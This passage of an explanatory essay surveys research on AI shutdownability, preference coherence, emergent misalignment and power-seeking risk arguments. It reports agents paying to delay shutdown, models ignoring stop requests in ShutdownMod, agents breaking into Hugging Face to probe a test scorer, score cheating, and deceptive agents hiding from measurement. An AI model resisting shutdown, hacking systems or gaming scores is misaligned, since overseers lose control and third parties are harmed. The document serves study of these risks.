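where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round it will get 0.9 times the basic reward for another short run and 1.11 times for a long one. Since it can't remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as possible.

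Cullen and colleagues trained agents on grids of up to five by five squares, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on new grids. Agents with an ordinary reward collected 64 to 67 per cent of the coins available for the run length they chose, and almost always chose the same run length on a given grid. Agents with the new reward collected 74 per cent and varied their run length. Cullen and colleagues suspect that this randomness helped by preventing the agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training grids.

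The June version reports tests of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neutrality is 1 if a model chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available score that the model achieves for the length it chooses.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
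| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The results on paying to delay shutdown are the most informative, because the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. The models had not simply learned to choose at random, since that would have moved the average probability toward 0.5. In an earlier test, training reduced how often Llama-3.2-3B chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. That result is harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would have scored about the same.

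The training also fell well short of the theory, which requires that an agent never give anything up to change its shutdown time. After training, Qwen still gave that choice a probability of 0.30 on average. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every possible shutdown time, so it had learned something closer to leaving shutdown alone in general. The questions were also multiple-choice, with the options and their scores listed in the prompt, which is very different from an agent discovering for itself how to avoid being switched off.

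### Objections to the proposal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that these gaps impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. On one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press the button and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent with the intended gaps presses it half the time, so it collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would still press the button only half the time and would collect 51 on average. It would score perfectly on the usefulness measure in both cases.

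Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay her taxes because she will be richer that way whether or not she goes to jail, ignoring how not paying affects her chance of going to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always tried to collect more coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, and might then resist shutdown. The June version suggests that companies could train agents to work well on tasks where they cannot affect the shutdown time, but its experiments do not test how much useful work such an agent would do when it can affect that time.

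Thorstad also doubts that the gaps are necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. People who urgently ask a system to stop may also know of a disaster that it has failed to foresee, so an agent that cares about avoiding disasters, or about what people want, would have a reason to comply.

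This objection assumes that the agent has such concerns. Thornley's proposal is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and a paperclip maximizer would treat a request to stop only as a warning that someone was about to interfere. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of perfect obedience without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He adds that anyone who expects such indifference should argue for it. The disagreement is about how badly training might go wrong. Cullen and colleagues admit that training robust gaps might be as hard as training good goals, but they hope it will be easier because developers can easily observe how long an agent chose to run.

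A gap in an agent's preferences also does not make it obey. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted requests to stop into recorded programming tasks and tested seven current models, none of them trained to have these gaps. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In recorded sessions with software developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished.

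In these tests the models had to choose to stop. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one might choose either, so it would sometimes carry on. The gaps in its preferences remove its reason to use resources to gain more time, but they don't give it a reason to comply, so developers would have to train obedience separately. Developers might also want an agent to avoid being shut down by a saboteur, which could require the effort that the gaps are supposed to prevent. When Biyani and colleagues hid false requests in files and gave the models no way to check them, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

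### Whether the safety comes from irrationality

Incoherent preferences do not by themselves make an agent easier to shut down. Suppose an AI has no preference between making steel paperclips and making brass ones, even when it could make slightly more of one than the other. Its preferences violate completeness, but it can't make either kind after it has been switched off, so it has the usual reason to stay on. An AI with circular preferences among steel, brass and copper paperclips has the same reason.

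But some coherent agents might accept shutdown. Cullen and colleagues mention proposals to give an agent a goal that expires after a certain time, or the goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as a means of achieving it. Such agents could satisfy all four axioms. However, an agent that wants to be shut down could misbehave to provoke it.

In Thornley's proposal, the safety comes from the agent having no preference between runs of different lengths. Incomplete preferences allow this in every case while the agent still cares how well it does within each length. Suppose a coherent agent were indifferent between the short run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 10. It prefers a long run that scores 10 to one that scores 8, so it would also have to prefer the short run to the long run that scores 8, and it might give something up to be shut down early. It could avoid all preferences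 between different lengths only by not caring how well it did within each length, and then it would be useless.

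## What current AI systems show

Most of the agents discussed so far are hypothetical, but researchers can study some of the same questions in real language models. Some have measured how consistently models fail and whether their preferences are coherent. Others have measured how much skill models keep after training has made them behave badly.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. To find out, they gave models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from answering differently on different attempts. The error on each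 question is then

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

Statisticians usually apply this split to many copies of a model, each trained separately. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model and varied the worked examples that came before each question, as well as the random choices the model makes when it produces text. Their main version scores a model by how much probability it gives to the right answer. They found the same pattern with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer and is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a question has one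 tempting wrong answer, and on each attempt a model puts all its confidence in either that answer or the right one:

| How often the model is right | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best model has the highest error-incoherence. In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the chance of a right answer, so an excellent model whose rare mistakes are slips can have a high value.

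The tests covered several kinds of work:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of scientific reasoning and general knowledge
- SWE-bench, where a model repairs faults in real software and automated tests check the repair
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives
- an artificial task, where small models built for the experiment imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface

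Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice tests, they collected three answers for each of ten different sets of worked examples. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were among the most advanced available at the time of the research, in summer 2025, but newer models have since superseded all the tested models.

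### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, though the size of the effect varied. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's errors were less consistent than o3-mini's at first, but o3-mini's became inconsistent faster. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes made almost equally inconsistent errors at a given length of reasoning, although the larger ones got more answers right. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

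The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became more consistent on the easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error.

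The result was clearer on the artificial task, where the small models' bias fell much faster than their variance as they grew. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. But the smallest models were biased because they were too weak to follow the right path, not because they had a different goal.

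Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and compared averages of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. Averaging nine attempts by the best model in the table above would reduce its variance from 0.18 to 0.02, the same as its squared bias, and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world can't always do this. It can draft an email several times before sending the best version, but some actions, such as deleting a database, take effect on the first attempt.

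Telling a model to reason for longer also made its errors slightly more consistent, except with Sonnet 4. This doesn't necessarily contradict the main result, because a model given a larger reasoning budget may use the extra text to check its work, while a model that happens to reason for longer than usual on a particular question may be struggling.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Their conclusion may not hold if developers train a model on an objective that differs from the one they had in mind, which can add to the model's bias, or consistent error. Hägele and colleagues believe this difference was negligible in their tasks, where the right answers were clear. But they worry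 that when developers specify the objective badly, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve, because greater skill reduces the other errors but not this one. A skilled agent trained on the wrong objective would then fail consistently, much as a paperclip maximizer would.

### Inconsistent errors and incoherent goals

In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an agent pursues a goal coherently. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would count as almost entirely "incoherent" because nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it would hardly ever go wrong, so there is no reason to expect it to be bad at pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every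 question is perfectly coherent.

The measure also differs from incoherence of preferences. An AI with circular preferences might make the same losing trades every time it met the same trader, so its behaviour would be completely consistent across attempts. A paperclip maximizer could have perfectly coherent preferences and still make a different mistake on each attempt at a hard engineering problem.

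Bias isn't a reliable sign of a wrong goal either. In the main results for the multiple-choice tests, the Anthropic and OpenAI models had to state a probability for every option. If a model gave each of four options 25 per cent on every attempt, its answers would have no variance, so all its error would count as bias, even though those probabilities would express only uncertainty about the answer.

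A commenter on the post adds that varied behaviour can be the best policy. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent has to be unpredictable, and an agent searching for new ideas should vary what it tries. A measure of consistency could treat this variation as noise even when the agent is pursuing its goal as well as possible.

Another commenter considers the main trend obvious, because people and monkeys also make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect models to deliberately pursue a bad goal more often on those tasks. Ordinary mistakes would therefore make up a larger share of the errors on hard questions, which models also reason about for longest.

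Hägele and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. For each question, they compared attempts whose reasoning was longer than the median with those whose reasoning was shorter. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent, even though both groups were right about equally often. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But the questions may still explain it if a short argument can support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more even if long reasoning didn't make a model less coherent.

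RobertM also disputes the results for model size. He says that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed about the same as models got larger. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent in the hardest group.

The best defence of the study in the comments is that low bias is some evidence that a model isn't a skilled agent with a bad goal. Such an agent would usually know the best way to achieve its goal, so it would take the same harmful course each time. If it picked a new goal at random on each occasion, it would keep undoing its own work. RobertM answers that a deceptive agent could look friendly and slightly confused for as long as anyone was measuring it. The tests do little to rule this out, because they measure errors on questions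 with known answers, and a deceptive agent would have every reason to answer those correctly.

Someone replying on behalf of the study agreed with some of the criticism. They acknowledged that the word "coherence" had confused readers and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract that RobertM quotes uses "incoherence".

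An agent can also be incoherent in a looser sense, when its parts work against each other, and a powerful agent can be quite incoherent in this way. One commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Another suggests that a capable agent can often limit the damage from its own disorder and may gain more by pursuing its projects than by making itself more coherent. These examples resemble Bales's company boards, which remain effective despite circular preferences. If they are typical, people can't infer that an AI is weak from the fact that it is disordered.

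### Whether models have stable preferences

Errors on science questions are only indirect evidence about a model's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about their preferences directly. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which it preferred. They presented the pairs in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

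They then assigned each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for inconsistent answers. According to their model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both have a spread of 1, the probability of choosing *x* is about 76 per cent. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the more nearly its preferences form a single ranking.

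As the models became larger and more capable, the fit improved and cycles became rarer. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1 per cent for the largest models. Freedom from cycles is much closer to the coherence that matters for money pumps than anything Hägele and colleagues measured.

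Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive, which they interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. This is weak evidence about the preferential gaps that interest Thornley, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". To distinguish a gap from indifference, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, and see whether the model then reliably chose it.

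The two studies are compatible, because a model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in physics. Similarly, a person may know which of two cities she would rather live in, but give a different answer each time she tries to multiply two long numbers in her head.

A more serious doubt is whether the rankings guide what models do, since a model can state a preference without acting on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. The most capable was GPT 5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded. Again, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Several models strongly favored whichever option came first or whichever came second, so Wang and colleagues estimated that bias and removed it from their scores.

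Some of the preferences look odd. The models were less willing to do the longer version of a tedious task, such as alphabetizing words, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors, and this difference grew with capability. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also disliked work in real estate, and Wang and colleagues found no obvious cause for this in training. This aversion might be arbitrary in Parfit's sense, or it might reflect some feature of the tasks that nobody has identified. Either way, models can have such preferences and still perform well on tests of general ability.

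Other recent work is less favourable to the idea that each model has one stable set of values:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models. They correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had kept aside for testing, but the study also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour.
- *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated.
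- Wang and colleagues mention research by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who also studied actual choices and found only moderate coherence.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, asking models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be equally happy with the first item or with the second plus $20. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. But the models were judging what somebody else wanted, so the inconsistency may be due more to weak arithmetic or poor understanding of people than to incoherent goals.

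A model can pass a test for cyclic preferences and still fail a test of how strongly it prefers one item to another, because ranking items correctly is easier than saying how much better one is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models can look rational in some narrow settings and fragile in others. It recommends using such tests to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function. That seems right for current models. The trend toward fewer cycles has held up in new experiments, but so far only in answers to short questions and choices between small tasks.

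### Skill after harmful training

The other body of evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model long since superseded, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers, such as advice to use violence to make quick money, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

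*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code with an educational purpose. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the code's apparent purpose seems to matter.

If bad goals came with poor reasoning, these models should also have become worse at ordinary problems. In the most systematic test of this, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on topics outside the training examples. They also tested the models' ability to answer science questions, solve arithmetic problems and follow instructions.

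They measure the change in each bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to grow:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of cases before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 sets. The last column shows the change in the percentage of responses that judges considered coherent. Here, "coherent" means only that the model understood the prompt and replied meaningfully.

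| Model | Shift toward bad behaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

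Six of the eight models kept their ability almost unchanged, and four of those six behaved considerably worse. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B shifted toward bad behaviour by nearly the same amount, but one improved slightly on the tests and the other lost almost six points. Ministral, whose behaviour changed most, also lost the most ability. Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence, since a model that knows less will also give more false answers.

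The fall in coherent responses is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-8B scored a point higher on the tests of ability, but far more of its free-form answers were confused or meaningless. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning, because the size of the drop did not correspond to the size of the shift toward bad behaviour. They measured bad behaviour only in the responses that remained coherent, which may be an unrepresentative sample.

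Turner and colleagues (2025) caused the same effect with much less disruption, using bad advice instead of insecure code and making only very small changes to a model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who made changes to a Qwen2.5 model so small that it remained coherent more than 99 per cent of the time while misbehaving. They also found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controlled the effect. Adding it to the original model made up to 50 per cent of responses misaligned, and removing it from the altered model stopped the misaligned responses. If one adjustment can turn bad behaviour on and off while the model remains coherent, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on general damage to its reasoning.

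Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked the process during training. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 other models, training each one twice. Only the two largest of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, and its behaviour on other topics got worse only after that. On average, developers who stopped training just before the misalignment appeared would keep 93 per cent of that skill. This average covers only insecure code, so it isn't evidence that the models' other abilities survived.

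In this study, larger models were more prone to the effect, which would be surprising if bad goals were a symptom of low intelligence. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size among their eight models. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at first deteriorated more, though they acknowledge that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

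The effect may be less dependable than the first reports implied. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models into bad behaviour and back out of it. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training could quickly restore good behaviour. Most of that recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues used only one training run for each combination of model and examples, so they can't say how much their figures would change in a second run.

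Even if the effect were perfectly reliable, it would be limited evidence about irrational final goals. A model that recommends violence may not have acquired any new final goal. Domingues and colleagues mention two competing explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model can already play, or the model picks up on the intentions its training examples imply. On the first explanation, the model may keep its intelligence for the same reason an actor playing a murderer keeps hers, which is that she hasn't become a murderer. The behaviour is also wicked or harmful, whereas critics of the paperclip maximizer usually object that its goal is pointless.

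### Agents that aim at the score

A chatbot can give bad advice without planning. OpenAI agents gave a better example of skillfully pursuing a strange goal in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be acting more to understand how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

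Nobody involved in the test wanted the agents to break into a real company, and few people would think the information was worth a crime. But the agents were capable enough to work together and break in. The incident is therefore direct evidence that an agent with a trivial aim can cause serious trouble.

This is weaker evidence about final goals, because understanding a scorer is normally a means to a high score. Training may have rewarded high scores so often that the agents looked for ways to get them. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, that would be bias from a badly specified objective, and they expect such bias to persist as skill increases. Wanting a high score for its own sake may be foolish, but it isn't obviously more foolish than wanting money for its own sake, as people sometimes come to do.

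When a model cheats to raise its score, its skill also becomes harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider the estimates robust.

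The range results partly from uncertainty about whether to judge an agent by its own goal or its developers'. If an agent wants a high score and gets one by cheating, it has achieved its own goal but failed at the task its developers set. Miller and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that raises the number in its memory unit without doing the work. Cheating may also require planning that an ordinary score doesn't measure. An engineer who saw only the lower figure could conclude that the model's odd objective had made it less capable, when the model had used some of its ability to cheat.

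### Varying the goal alone

None of these studies varied the rationality of a goal while keeping everything else the same. Hägele and colleagues varied task length, task difficulty and model size. Mazeika and colleagues compared preferences across models that also differed in training and ability. In the work on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour, writing style and possibly knowledge at the same time.

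Domingues and colleagues used a control that is the best available starting point. For 12 of their 13 sets of harmful examples, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. Comparing the two copies' abilities would remove most of the effect of fine-tuning itself. But the copies would differ in how harmful their answers were, which is a different fault from arbitrariness.

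A more direct experiment would train two copies of one model to run a simulated factory. One copy would be rewarded for every paperclip, and the other for every paperclip not made on a Tuesday. Researchers could then test both copies at their own factory jobs and at unrelated tasks, such as planning a journey or choosing between scientific theories. If judging goals and planning how to reach them depend on the same ability, the second copy should do worse both in the factory and at the unrelated tasks. If the Tuesday exception only makes the factory job harder, the second copy should do worse only there. If it does as well as the first copy at both, the exception has not impaired it in either way.

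Cullen and colleagues' coin-collecting experiment similarly examined a structural fault, preferential gaps. The gaps did not make the agents worse at collecting coins within a run, but those agents had no abilities outside the game for the gaps to impair.

In the factory experiment, a language model that has learned to avoid making paperclips on Tuesdays might still have all the values it absorbed from its original training, and treat the rule as an odd instruction from an employer. It could then still plan well, for the same reason that people could if aliens paid them to make paperclips. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the model follows the rule when nobody rewards it for doing so, and when breaking the rule would serve all its other apparent goals.

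## What a loss of effectiveness would change in the arguments for catastrophic risk

Suppose someone ran the factory experiment and found that an arbitrary goal made an AI 30 per cent less effective. How much safer people would be depends on which steps in the argument for catastrophe require an effective agent, how fast AI is improving, and whether having an arbitrary goal also gives the AI less reason to want power.

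### The argument from power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a detailed version of the argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) labels. The last column of the table shows where a loss of effectiveness would affect the argument.

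| Premise | Claim | What a loss of effectiveness could change |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build such systems | Systems with the fault would reach the required level later, or never |
| Incentives | People will have strong reasons to build them | A less effective system is worth less to its owner |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | Poor performance could make the faulty systems less attractive |
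| Power-Seeking | Some systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | Weaker systems would do less damage, and might not think the attempt worthwhile |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | People could stop a weaker system more easily |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe | Nothing |

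Carlsmith gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He put the overall risk at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. If a loss of effectiveness halved the probability of Disempowerment and changed nothing else, it would halve the overall risk.

The last premise is a value judgement, and irrational final goals may even strengthen it. Thorstad mentions the possible objection that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. That would hardly reassure anyone who thinks the replacements would pursue something pointless.

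### Capability and the share applied coherently

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that very intelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently enough to take over the world. He asked scientists he knew to rank 60 living things, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a fixed and consistent set of goals explains what they do. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and warns that the scientists often disagreed about coherence. Hägele and colleagues later tested the idea by measuring the consistency of language models' errors.

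In a LessWrong discussion of the survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, several readers suspected that the judges had confused coherence with simplicity. One pointed out that an oak tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but a thirsty oak in a box would not pull a lever to get water. The same commenter thought that the choice of organizations might explain the result for them. An organization can become well known by being either intelligent or coherent, so a list of well-known organizations leaves out most of those that are neither. The two qualities could then appear negatively correlated in the list even if they were unrelated among organizations in general.

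Even if intelligence does reduce coherence, more intelligent agents could still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this, and suggests that

effective capability ≈ total capability × share applied coherently

An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 50% of it coherently has an effective capability of 50. If its successor has a capability of 1,000 and applies only 20% of it coherently, the successor's effective capability is 200, four times as high despite the lower coherence. The coherent share would have to fall to 5% to cancel the tenfold increase in capability.

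One LessWrong commenter argues that the usual arguments about risk still hold despite Sohl-Dickstein's objection if "intelligence" in them means the same product, intelligence multiplied by coherence. Another points out that people may be far less coherent than amoebas and still destroy them by pouring bleach down a drain. This example shows that a large enough difference in power can outweigh incoherence, but not that incoherence leaves an agent's effectiveness unharmed.

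### How long a loss would delay the danger

Some faults could permanently keep an agent too ineffective to be dangerous. One example is a mind that deletes most of its own software as soon as it starts running, provided that its successors do the same. But if AI keeps improving, a fault that always reduces an agent's effectiveness by 30 per cent only delays the danger, because a later system with the fault will eventually be as effective as an earlier one without it.

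Researchers often track progress by METR's time horizon for tasks that models complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between these. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave a figure of roughly four months.

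If a fault removes a fixed share of an agent's effectiveness, the delay is

delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − loss))

A system that loses 30 per cent of its effectiveness needs to improve by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, to recover it. That is about half a doubling, which takes two months if the doubling time is four months. A loss of 90 per cent requires a tenfold improvement, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the same rate. The table gives the delay in months for three doubling times.

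| Loss of effectiveness | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 9.7 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| 99% | 19.4 | 26.6 | 42.8 |

Even the longest of these delays is less than four years, which makes little difference to an argument about what will happen by 2070. A delay of that length would be much more useful to people trying to make a particular system safe before a competitor releases the next one.

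The calculation assumes the trend continues. If progress stopped just after ordinary systems became dangerous, a system 90 per cent less effective might never catch up. METR (May 2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is becoming harder to tell whether the trend is continuing.

The time horizon may also be a poor guide to danger. An AI that wanted to take control of a country would have to keep secrets, persuade people and recover from mistakes, but METR's tasks mostly test other skills. A 30 per cent loss in one of the abilities it needs might ruin the plan or make no difference to it. And because METR measures what models accomplish, its figures already reflect any faults that affect their work on those tasks. Subtracting another 30 per cent for such a fault would count it twice.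 A LessWrong commenter makes the same criticism of lowering estimates of an agent's power because it is incoherent.

Finally, the loss may change as systems improve. In the example based on Sohl-Dickstein's product, effective capability grows fourfold while total capability grows tenfold. If total capability doubles every four months, the tenfold increase takes 13.3 months, and effective capability doubles every 6.6 months. If this pattern continued for 40 months, total capability would grow about a thousandfold and effective capability 64-fold. A system with a constant coherent share would reach the same 64-fold increase in 24 months, so the delay would have grown to 16 months. Effective capability would stop growing only if the coherent share halved every time total capability doubled. The mixed results for larger language models don't support such a steep decline.

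Sceptics can reply that people will have their own AI systems to defend them. If those systems do not have the fault, they will always be ahead of faulty systems of the same age. The faulty systems will still reach each level of danger later, but their disadvantage will be permanent. This relative disadvantage is a better argument for safety than the absolute loss of effectiveness, but it requires defenders to have systems without the fault and to trust them. An attacker could also make up for a 30 per cent disadvantage by using 43 per cent more computing power, if effectiveness increases in proportion to computing power.

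### What makes power attractive

An irrational final goal could also make an agent safer by giving it less reason to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) examines this incentive mathematically for agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results or change how likely they are.

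Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, one of which lets it do everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

These proofs apply equally to sensible and foolish goals. Tarsney excludes only agents that value every outcome equally, and he assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order. The theorem makes no difference between an agent that values a trillion paperclips highly and a well-fed population not at all, and an agent with the reverse values. Knowing that an agent's goal is pointless therefore doesn't help us predict whether it wants power in this sense.

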